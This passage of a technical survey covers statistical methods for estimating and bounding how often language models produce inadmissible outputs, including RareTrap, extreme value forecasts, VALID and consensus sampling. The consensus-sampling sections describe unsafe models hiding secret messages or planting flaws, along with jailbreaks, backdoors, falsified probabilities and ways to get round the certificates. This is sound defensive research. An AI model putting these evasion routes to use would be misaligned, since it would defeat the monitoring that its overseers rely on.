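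The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, from 3,700 evaluations. If all the samples were independent, its standard error would be about 17 percent of the estimate. Sending the model 3,700 random prompts would produce fewer than one inadmissible reply on average, with a standard error of about 108 percent. The samples are not independent, because each changed prompt resembles the one it came from, so the real advantage over random prompts is smaller.

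The next table gives some of the other results. All the models received prompts from the same distribution.

| Model | Reply length, tokens | Estimated probability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 20,000 | 0.00034 | 3,700 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 20,000 | 0.0013 | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 | 0.0039 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort tested | 20,000 | 0.013 | 1,900 |
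| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 | 1.0 | 200 |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the random prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a result, many of the 1,000 starting prompts never got a normal reply.

The probabilities depend heavily on how the prompts are generated. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens that a formula builds from 200 random numbers and the token vocabulary of a small language model, called the surrogate. When Eshra and colleagues changed the surrogate for Nemotron-Nano-9B from the model itself to Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated probability that Nemotron would give a 20,000-token reply fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. They say the figures are meant for comparing models on the same prompts and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

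RareTrap estimates the failure probability without guaranteeing a bound on it. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four configurations, running it five times in each. In every configuration, the average of the five runs was inside the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those tests.

Ties between replies can bias the result. If 15 percent of the replies are at or above the threshold because many have the same length, the correct factor is 0.15, but the formula still uses 0.1. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row. The formula would have divided the estimate by ten even though the threshold had not risen, and the published table leaves that estimate blank.

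A more basic weakness is that RareTrap relies on its stages leading to the failure. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular code word, in which case it always gives a 20,000-token reply. Prompts that nearly contain the code word get ordinary replies, so selecting for longer replies doesn't bring the search any closer to the code word. RareTrap would miss this kind of failure, just as importance sampling does with a bad proposal.

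### Estimating probabilities as low as one in a billion

Researchers can measure the accuracy of such methods only in cases where the true probability is known. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created such cases with very small models of one, two and four layers. The prompts were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The models always chose their most probable next token, so only the prompt was random. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token.

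They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 prompts, about 4.3 billion. They then chose 256 target tokens for each model and distribution, all with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and allowed each estimation method only 2^16, or 65,536, runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would usually find no example of the target. (Even the reference values are rough at the bottom of the range, since an event with probability 10^−9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion trials.)

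Two of the methods used importance sampling on the prompts. They searched for prompts that made the target token more likely, then weighted the results. One treated the positions in the prompt as independent, and the other allowed for combinations of tokens.

The other two methods do not need to find a prompt that produces the target token. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), takes n random prompts and records the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next-token scores. It splits each prompt's activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent, so that any first part can be combined with any second part. This gives n² combinations, and QLD estimates the probability as the share of them that would produce the target token. With 65,536 prompts there are 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of 10^−9.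 The estimate can be wrong because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD on average. The remaining method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always giving the same answer.

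Methods that don't search for examples remain of interest because some failures are almost impossible to find. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can work backwards to an input. No search would find an input that gives a chosen code, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^−256.

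Their score divides by the estimate, q, so it doesn't work when the estimate is zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester couldn't make this adjustment without knowing the true probabilities. They repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

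Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that works in stages, like RareTrap, but on the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from token to token.

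The best method depended on the score. When the score penalized over- and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD beat the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. Penalizing underestimates more is reasonable in safety work, but QLD's tendency to overestimate has only been observed on these small models, so its estimates can't be treated as upper bounds.

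A single token from a four-layer model is also very different from a harmful reply by a chatbot. The study gives evidence about which methods fail and how, but not about the accuracy of any estimate for a large model.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of a million future prompts will be, after testing only a thousand. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the prompts with the highest failure probabilities in the test. They convert each r(x) to a score,

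ψ = −ln(−ln r(x)),

which rises with r(x). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that under fairly general conditions the top end of many distributions has a simple form. In the form that Jones and colleagues assume, the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ satisfies

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for high scores, where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To find the level that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for ψ.

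In terms of r(x), each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln r(x) by a constant factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues at the same rate:

| Share of prompts | Failure probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (observed) | 0.00000001 |
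| 1 in 1,000 (observed) | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.00003 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.003 |

Small errors in the observed values grow as the line extends. If the second value had been about three times higher, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would have been six times higher.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made predictions by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

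| | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts from the fitted line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were better, and 86 percent of those for misuse were within a factor of ten.

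To avoid sampling thousands of outputs per prompt, most of these tests replaced r(x) with the probability of one particular harmful text, or of a key word within it. A model can compute this in a single pass, but a prompt may make that text unlikely and other harmful texts likely. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance-sampling estimates of r(x) instead. They estimated r(x) for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30 percent of them to predict the worst values among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with r(x) at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

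1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions were close to the observed values. But if the rewordings were split at random, as the paper's description suggests, versions of the same request were on both sides of the split, which makes the task easier than predicting for new requests.

Extrapolation does not give a guaranteed bound either. The straight line is an approximation for extreme values, and the ten highest scores may not be extreme enough. The forecast is also valid only if test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Even then, if one prompt in a million contained a code word that always caused a failure, a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the line through the top ten scores would not account for it.

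### Adding up the tree of possible outputs

A tester who can see the generator's token probabilities doesn't have to sample. The possible outputs form a tree whose root is the prompt and whose branches each add a token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to it. One run of the model gives the probability of every branch from a given point.

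Suppose an output is inadmissible if it contains a forbidden word. After the prompt, the model produces "Yes" with probability 0.70, "No" with probability 0.29 and the forbidden word with probability 0.01. After "Yes", it stops with probability 0.90, produces the forbidden word with probability 0.02 and continues with another word with probability 0.08. After "No", the corresponding probabilities are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10.

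At any stage, the total probability of 1 divides into three parts. The bad part B belongs to outputs that already contain the forbidden word, the good part G to outputs that have ended without it, and the open part O to everything that the tester hasn't finished examining. In the worst case all the open outputs turn out bad, and in the best case none do, so

B ≤ r(x) ≤ B + O.

| Points examined | Bad | Good | Open | Bounds on r(x) |
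|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| The prompt | 0.010 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 to 1 |
| The prompt and "Yes" | 0.024 | 0.630 | 0.346 | 0.024 to 0.370 |
| The prompt, "Yes" and "No" | 0.053 | 0.862 | 0.085 | 0.053 to 0.138 |

After "Yes", for example, the forbidden word adds 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014 to the bad part, and stopping adds 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 to the good part. The bounds can only get closer together as the tester examines more points. If the checker is right and the probabilities are those of the model as users will run it, the bounds hold with certainty, so there is no δ.

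Beaver, a program from December 2025, automates this accounting for prefix-closed definitions of an admissible output. Chaudhary and colleagues used it in their email experiment. Their intervals were wide partly because the experiment used only 50 prompts, and probably also because some outputs were still unresolved when the program stopped.

### Why lower bounds come more easily

A lower bound requires finding only some of the bad outputs. One prefix that contains the forbidden word is enough, because every continuation of it is also inadmissible. If a prefix doesn't contain the word, the word may still come later, so the tester has to follow that prefix until the output ends.

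To prove that r(x) is at most one in a million, the tester therefore has to examine good outputs with a total probability of at least 0.999999. This is possible for a model that answers "Yes" or "No", but the number of outputs grows very quickly with their length. If the model has two equally likely choices at each token, there are about a million outputs of 20 tokens and 10^30 outputs of 100 tokens. Examining a million of the 100-token outputs would leave the upper bound on r(x) at almost exactly 1.

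Nazeri and colleagues (July 2026) pair an exact lower bound from harmful prefixes with an upper bound from sampling. In one of their tests, the lower bound was 4.25 × 10^−7 and the upper bound was 0.052. The lower bound proves that the model can produce a harmful output on that prompt. If the true probability were that low, ordinary sampling would take more than two million outputs on average to show this. The upper bound is more than 100,000 times higher, about what the two-sided Clopper–Pearson method gives after 70 harmless outputs. The search that produced the lower bound did nothing to reduce it, so the test leaves open a range of failure rates from about one in two million outputs to one in twenty.

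The search can help with the upper bound if it has also examined a large share of the good outputs. The tester then needs to sample only from the open part, by choosing an open prefix in proportion to its probability and letting the generator finish it. If k such outputs contain no failure, then with 95 percent confidence

r(x) ≤ B + 3·O/k, approximately.

In the small tree, if 1,000 samples from the open part were all admissible, the upper bound would fall from 0.138 to about 0.0533, just above the lower bound of 0.053. For long replies, where 99 percent of the probability might remain open after an extensive search, the same method would save only 1 percent of the samples.

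## Bounds that hold for every prompt by comparison with a trusted model

Sampling outputs for some prompts gives no upper bound on the failure probability for untested prompts, and an attacker will look for such prompts. A developer can cover all prompts by ensuring that the generator never gives an output much more probability than a trusted reference model does. If the reference model almost never fails, the generator will rarely fail.

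### The event inequality

Let p be the generator and q the reference model. Suppose that for every output y,

p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · q(y|x).

The number k counts bits, so k = 3 lets the generator give an output at most eight times the probability that the reference model gives it. For any set of outputs E, adding up both sides over the members of E gives

p(E|x) = Σ p(y|x) ≤ Σ 2^k · q(y|x) = 2^k · q(E|x).

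If the reference model produces dangerous advice with probability 10^−9 and k = 3, the generator produces it with probability at most 8 × 10^−9. The proof uses no property of E, so nobody has to define "dangerous advice" or build a checker for it. The bound also has no δ, because the proof does not rely on test data.

### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this inequality to limit copying. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, the reference model never had access to C. A generator is k-near access-free if the inequality holds for every such work and its reference model. A model that had no access to a poem is very unlikely to reproduce it by accident, so a near access-free generator is also unlikely to reproduce it.

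Training a separate reference model for every work would be far too expensive. Instead, a developer can split the training data into two parts, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each part. For any work, one of the two models, q₁ and q₂, has then never seen it. The generator combines them by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and rescaling:

p(y|x) = min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)) / Z,

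where Z is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all outputs. Z measures how much the models overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. Since p(y|x) is at most q₁(y|x)/Z and at most q₂(y|x)/Z, the inequality holds for both models with k = log₂(1/Z).

Suppose q₁ has memorized a poem and gives it probability 0.5, q₂ gives it probability 10^−12, and Z is 0.25. The generator then outputs the poem with probability 10^−12 / 0.25 = 4 × 10^−12.

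Vyas and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, which limits only the average of log₂(p/q) over the generator's outputs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Suppose the generator fails one time in 100 and the reference model fails 2^100 times less often. These failures add only about one bit to the average, so the generator could still meet a one-bit limit. The theorem for the weaker condition therefore assumes that the log-ratio is rarely far from its average, and adds the probability of a large deviation to the bound.

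### How copying can still occur

The bound is useful only if the reference model is unlikely to produce an output in E. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it to be printed, even a reference model that was never trained on the poem will reproduce it. Vyas and colleagues accept this result because nobody blames a word processor when its user pastes in a copyrighted text. The same reasoning would be less reassuring if E were a set of dangerous instructions.

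Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that near access-free generators can also copy protected text when the user has supplied none of it. One way is for the user to ask for the text piece by piece, with prompt i requesting the i-th bit of a 1,000-bit text. A reference model without access to the text guesses each bit correctly half the time, and the generator is always right. The generator's probability of giving any answer is at most twice the reference model's, so k = 1 on every prompt. After 1,000 prompts the user has the whole text, which the reference model would have produced with probability 2^−1,000. In general, the factor 2^k for one prompt becomes 2^(nk) over n prompts.

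The other route needs only one prompt. Cohen proves that, for a suitably chosen training procedure, the combined generator can reproduce a work word for word when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose, for example, that q₁ always answers the prompt with a memorized poem, while q₂ picks at random from a trillion texts, one of which is the poem. The poem is then the only output that both models can produce. Z is 10^−12, and rescaling raises the poem's probability to 1. The inequality still holds, but k is about 40 bits, which is too large to limit the poem's probability. A developer could prevent this by having the generator abstain when Z is small.

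Cohen notes that the definition may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. Duplication makes it hard to apply in practice, because a passage from a novel may also appear in reviews and on fan sites, and a model trained on those has still been exposed to the novel. Cohen's own definition covers everything a user does with the model, including any number of prompts. It requires that a user who would be unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without that work also be unlikely to copy it using the real model.

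### Domain certification

Emde and colleagues adapt the idea to keep a chatbot on topic. Their reference model, the guide G, is a small language model that they train from scratch on text from the target domain alone. The large model L writes the replies, and G scores them without seeing the prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

1. L draws a reply y to the prompt x. Let N be its length in tokens.
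2. VALID returns y if log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN, where k is now an allowance per token.
3. Otherwise it discards y and tries again, up to T times in all, and then abstains.

The bound follows from the probability of returning a particular reply y in one particular round. VALID must reach that round, which has probability at most 1, and L must then draw y, which has probability L(y|x). If y fails the test in step 2, VALID never returns it. If y passes, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Adding up T rounds gives, for the combined system M,

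M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has optimized.

Suppose L gives each token of two 20-token replies a probability of 0.1, so that each reply has probability 10^−20. G gives each token a probability of 0.05 in the on-topic reply and 0.01 in the off-topic reply. The log-ratio per token is 1 bit for the on-topic reply and 3.3 bits for the off-topic one, so k = 2 accepts the former and rejects the latter. With T = 1, the bound on the off-topic reply is (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−28, for any prompt. The bound on the on-topic reply is (4 × 0.05)^20, or about 10^−14. This is well above the 10^−20 that L gives the reply, so the bound does not restrict it.

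VALID is more likely to reject a reply when L(y|x) is higher, so a prompt that makes a particular off-topic reply likely, such as "Repeat after me", also makes VALID more likely to reject it. To get the reply past VALID, an attacker has to find a prompt under which L would hardly ever write it.

### The medical test

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as L and a guide with 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on PubMedQA, a set of questions and answers about medical research, and then on L's replies to such questions. They used non-medical answers from SQuAD, a general question-answering dataset, to represent the forbidden set. They allowed one attempt per prompt (T = 1) and chose k so that the largest bound on any of these SQuAD answers equaled a target ε. At ε = 10^−5, VALID rejected 15 percent of the medical answers.

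They then measured how much VALID lowered L's benchmark score. A question counted as correct only if L picked the right option (yes, no or maybe) and VALID accepted the reference answer written out in full. The score was 73.4 percent without VALID, 66.7 percent at ε = 10^−5 and 47.7 percent at ε = 10^−10. Under the stricter certificate, VALID therefore rejected the reference answers to about a third of the questions that L had answered correctly.

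These scores only approximate the accuracy a user would see, because VALID was applied to the reference answers rather than to answers generated by L. Allowing more attempts would reduce refusals. In a separate test, allowing five attempts roughly halved the rejections of medical replies at most settings, while increasing the bound by only a factor of five.

The guide, a small model trained only on the target domain, was not accurate enough to use alone. On an artificial task of rearranging characters, it produced valid sequences 60 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the larger general model.

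### Many unlikely strings

With ε = 10^−10, the certificate states that each listed off-topic answer has a probability of at most 10^−10, whatever the prompt. It does not state that the chance of getting some off-topic answer is at most 10^−10. An attacker who wants instructions for tax fraud doesn't care about the exact wording. If the instructions contain 20 places where either of two words would do, there are about a million versions of them:

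| Places with two possible wordings | Number of versions | Limit on their total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0000001 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.11 |
| 34 | 17 billion | 1 (vacuous) |

The table shows how large the total could be if every version were at the limit. Many versions may have much smaller bounds, but the certificate covers only the strings on the list.

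Emde and colleagues give a sum that would bound the total probability of a forbidden output, but they consider it intractable because they cannot list the forbidden set. They instead use the largest bound on any single string, which a finite sample of strings estimates better than it estimates the sum. But their example of how to choose ε conflates the two quantities. They suggest ε ≈ 10^−9 for a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from the listed set per year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so any one listed string would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. For a list of 10,000 strings, the limit is about 3,150 appearances a year in total.

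With the event inequality, a tester could bound the probability of forbidden replies without listing them. If VALID allowed a fixed number of bits, K, for a whole reply instead of k bits per token, the total probability of forbidden replies would be at most 2^K · T · G(F), where F is the forbidden set. G does not depend on the prompt, so G(F) is a single number, and a tester could bound it by sampling from G and counting the forbidden samples. If three million samples contained no forbidden text, G(F) would be below 10^−6 at 95 percent confidence. With K = 10 and T = 1, the chance of a forbidden reply would then be at most about 0.001 on every prompt.

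Such a small allowance would reject good replies. In the example with 20-token replies, the on-topic reply uses one bit per token, so a 10-bit allowance would reject it and any similar reply longer than ten tokens. An allowance per token avoids this, but the factor then grows with the length of the reply. In the medical test, k = 5.35 best separated medical answers from the others. At that setting the factor for a 20-token reply is 2^107, or about 10^32, and no feasible number of samples from G could show that G(F) is small enough to compensate.

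### Consensus sampling

VALID depends on a single guide. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider a developer who has m models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their main concern is harm that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a security hole planted in a long program or a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The method needs to sample from each model and to calculate the probability that each model gives to any output. Each round has two steps:

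1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability of y under all m models. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all m.

If no round accepts an output, the method abstains after T rounds. (Kalai and colleagues write R for the number of rounds.)

The chance that a round proposes y is the average of its m probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels this average, so the chance that a round proposes and accepts y is simply the average of the s smallest probabilities. That is no larger than the average over any other s models, including the s that are least likely to produce an unsafe output. Summing over all unsafe outputs, the chance that a given round returns one is at most the average risk of the s safest models. By the union bound over T rounds,

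P(unsafe output) ≤ T × (average risk of the s safest models).

This is the event inequality again, with the average of the s safest models as the reference model and T in place of 2^k.

Take three models with s = 2. A and B are safe, and C always produces an unsafe output. There are only three possible outputs:

| Output | A | B | C | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
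|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply 1 | 0.599 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.1995 | 0.3327 | 0.60 |
| Good reply 2 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.3333 | 0.60 |
| Unsafe reply | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.3340 | 0.003 |

A system that picked a model at random would produce the unsafe reply a third of the time. Consensus sampling proposes it just as often but almost always rejects it. The averages of the two smallest values add up to Z = 0.4005, the chance that a round accepts anything, so the chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^T:

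| Rounds T | Chance of abstaining | Chance of the unsafe reply | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.0010 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

The risk levels off at 0.001/Z, or about 0.0025, however many rounds the developer allows. Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that matches consensus sampling on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk factor must have the same output distribution.

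An experiment tested the method on images from the model Janus-Pro-7B, using 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. Consensus sampling never returned such an image, and its abstention rate was 37 percent with one round, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and zero with four. These rates are close to what the formula predicts, since Z was about one half.

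With only 30 prompts, the 95 percent interval for the rate of hidden messages extends to 12 percent. The test was also as easy as possible, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly, and the third source gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to everything else.

### When the models disagree

Separately trained models agree much less. If a majority of the models are safe, Kalai and colleagues bound the abstention rate using the overlap between safe models, which is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of their probabilities. With three models and s = 2, an overlap of 0.2 keeps the chance of abstaining below 0.9^T after T rounds, or about 35 percent after ten rounds.

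The overlap can shrink toward zero as outputs get longer. Suppose models A and B differ only in how they choose between equally good words. At each of many independent choices between two such words, A picks the first 60 percent of the time and B picks it 40 percent of the time.

| Number of choices | Overlap between A and B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000002 |

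With 1,000 choices, consensus sampling would almost always abstain, even though both models are safe and write equally well. Real models may abstain less often, because a model that has started in one style tends to continue in it, whatever style it usually uses. In experiments, however, Vyas and colleagues found little overlap between models they had trained in the same way.

The method is therefore better suited to short or tightly constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small trusted model write the text using short hints from several large models. They leave testing this idea to future work.

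### When the models fail together

If all the models tend to fail on the same prompt, agreement between them gives no protection. Suppose a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) raises the failure probability of both A and B to 0.5. The bound is then 0.5 for one round and 1 for two, which is vacuous. Some jailbreaks work on many different models. The method is better suited to backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than m − s of the models.

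Long use also weakens the guarantee, as it does for near access-freeness. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models have no more influence than they would by choosing one of T outputs drawn from the safe models, or choosing to return none. Each choice among these T + 1 options can carry at most log₂(T + 1) bits. With four rounds this is 2.3 bits, so an attacker would need about 29 images to send the 67-bit card number. That is much slower than sending it in one image, but a busy system produces 29 images very quickly.

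### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for abstaining too often, especially when an adversary controls the unsafe models. The adversary can make these models give good outputs zero probability, as C does in the example, so the method is less likely to accept them. The extra abstentions make consensus sampling less useful, but they don't break the safety bound, which holds however the unsafe models behave.

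The proposed alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, keeps every rejected candidate. If all T rounds fail, it shortlists up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these it adds up the m − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the candidate with the largest total. Its risk is at most

T × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^T × ρ,

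where ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe.

The second term is negligible only when T is large compared with 1/Z. The paper treats it as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with T, but in the example with 1,000 word choices, Z could be as low as 10^−10, and the term would stay close to ρ for billions of rounds. The proof does not guarantee that ρ is below 1.

The three-model example shows the danger of using few rounds. With T = 2, both rounds reject their candidates 36 percent of the time. If either candidate is the unsafe reply, the last step returns it, because C gave it probability 1. The total risk is about 0.29, compared with 0.0016 for consensus sampling. With ten rounds, the last step is rarely needed and the risk is below 0.009. In this example, the extra answers at T = 2 come mostly from cases in which consensus sampling rightly abstained.

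The paper also adds a feedback step. When somebody judges a returned output unsafe, the system finds the model that gave that output the highest probability and stops using it for similar tasks. This could help with visible failures, but not with the hidden messages and planted flaws that consensus sampling is meant to prevent, because nobody would notice them.

### Trusting the reference model

A bound of this kind needs no assumption about which prompts users will send, which is its main advantage over a bound from test samples. However, it requires knowing that the reference model is safe on every prompt. Certifying a failure probability of 0.001 with k = 2 requires a reference model that fails with probability at most 0.00025 on every prompt, and testing it on a sample of prompts cannot show this for the rest. The evidence has to come from how the developer built the model, for instance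 by leaving a certain book out of its training data or training it only on medical texts. VALID's guide is easier to examine because it ignores the prompt, but this also means it cannot detect when a reply such as the tax chatbot's "Once a year" answers the wrong question.

The methods also need exact output probabilities. For a language model that writes its answer directly, a developer can get the probability of an answer by multiplying its token probabilities. Many current models produce hidden reasoning first. The probability of the visible answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can calculate exactly. A company that rents access to a model may not be able to get the token probabilities.

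The guarantee fails if the reported probabilities are false. Suppose model C still produces the unsafe reply every time, but its reported probability for that reply is 0.001, the same as for A and B. The average of the two smallest values then equals the average of all three, so consensus sampling accepts the reply whenever C proposes it. The risk in a single round rises from 0.001 to 0.334. The developer therefore has to calculate the probabilities from the models' weights and check that each model samples from the distribution those weights define.

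## Whether a generator can learn to avoid invalid outputs

The methods so far test, filter or restrain a trained generator. Valiant's original question was about learning, and its closest equivalent here is whether an algorithm can train a generator that, with high probability, rarely produces inadmissible outputs. Papers on this question call admissible outputs "valid". Many of them leave out prompts, so the generator has a single output distribution.

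### Learning with an invalidity oracle

A generative model trained only on valid examples can still produce invalid outputs. For example, a trigram model, which picks each word based only on the two before it, can learn from newspaper articles alone and still write nonsense, because no trigram model matches the way people write. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) examines what a learner can do if it can also check whether outputs are invalid. The learner has a class Q of candidate generators. It can draw examples from the true distribution p, all of them valid, and submit any output to an oracle that always reports correctly whether the output is invalid.

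The goal has two parts. Each example x from p costs a generator q a loss between 0 and M, and the loss is smaller when q gives x a higher probability. Let q* be the generator with the lowest average loss among those in Q that never produce an invalid output. The learner must return a generator q̂ for which

Loss(q̂) ≤ Loss(q*) + ε₁ and P(output of q̂ is invalid) ≤ ε₂.

The first condition rules out a learner that only repeats one training example, and the second rules out one that fits the data well but still produces many invalid outputs.

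Checking whether a finished generator meets the second condition takes only about 300 queries for ε₂ = 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, as in the zero-failure test. Finding a generator that meets both conditions can be far harder.

### Choosing from the given class

A proper learner must return a member of Q, while an improper learner may return any distribution. Hanneke and colleagues prove that proper learning can take exponentially many queries even when Q is a simple class of boxes.

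The construction can be described in terms of recipes, where a recipe is any subset of d ingredients. Each relevant generator has a list of permitted ingredients and includes each of them with probability one half. Every training example is a recipe with one ingredient, and a generator's loss is the share of these recipes that it can't produce. All recipes with fewer than d/6 ingredients are valid. Larger recipes are valid only if every ingredient comes from a secret list of d/3 ingredients.

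The best valid generator permits exactly the secret list and has a loss of 2/3. To get close enough to this loss, the learner must permit at least d/3 ingredients, and if even one of them is not on the secret list, more than a quarter of the recipes are invalid. So the learner has to find the list. Each training example shows only one ingredient, so the examples contain no information about the list. Hanneke and colleagues construct e^(d/216) possible lists that overlap so little that a query can rule out at most one. With 10,000 ingredients, there are about 10^20 possible lists.

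An improper learner can avoid solving the puzzle by choosing a generator outside Q, such as one that returns a random one-ingredient recipe. This generator's outputs are always valid, and its loss is zero.

### Combining rejected generators

Hanneke and colleagues also give an improper algorithm that works for any finite class:

1. Choose the generator in Q that best fits the training examples, among those that cannot produce any output on a list of known invalid ones.
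2. Draw T outputs from it and submit them to the oracle. If all are valid, return this generator.
3. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to step 1, for up to R rounds.

If no round succeeds, the algorithm picks one of the R rejected generators at random and filters its outputs. The filter keeps an output only if some generator from a later round could also produce it, and replaces any other output with a known valid one.

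The filtered generator rarely produces invalid outputs because of how the list grew. Suppose the chosen generator had probability ε₂/R or more of producing invalid outputs that a later generator could also produce. The T draws would then almost certainly have included one of these outputs, and step 1 would have excluded the later generator. Each later generator therefore lets through invalid outputs with probability below ε₂/R. There are fewer than R later generators, so the total probability is below ε₂.

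The filter also reduces coverage only slightly. It removes a valid example only if the chosen round was the last one whose generator could produce it. Each example has only one last round, so with a random choice of round the added loss is at most M/R on average.

The number of queries is of the order of

M² ln|Q| / (ε₁² ε₂),

where |Q| is the number of generators in the class. For a million generators, M = 1, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, this comes to about 138,000, but the expression omits constants. With the constants in the proof, the algorithm may run 320 rounds of about 690,000 queries each, or 220 million in total. No team of human reviewers could answer that many.

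The result also assumes that step 1, a hard optimization problem, can be solved, and that the class contains a generator that never produces invalid outputs. But a typical language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it can produce any text. Hanneke and colleagues extend the result to classes whose best generator produces invalid outputs with probability up to α. The query bound then grows with the cubes of 1/ε₁ and 1/ε₂, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists.

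### When fewer queries are enough

The exponential bound comes from a worst case in which the candidate generators look nothing like the data. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives two conditions that make the problem easier.

The learner needs no queries if Q contains the true distribution p and the learner minimizes the average of ln(1/q(x)), the usual training objective for language models. About ln|Q| / min(ε₁², ε₂) examples are then enough to learn a generator that is close to p and rarely produces invalid outputs. A generator that assigns probability to invalid outputs has less left for valid ones, so it fits the training examples worse. However, nobody can confirm that a class of models contains the true distribution of human writing.

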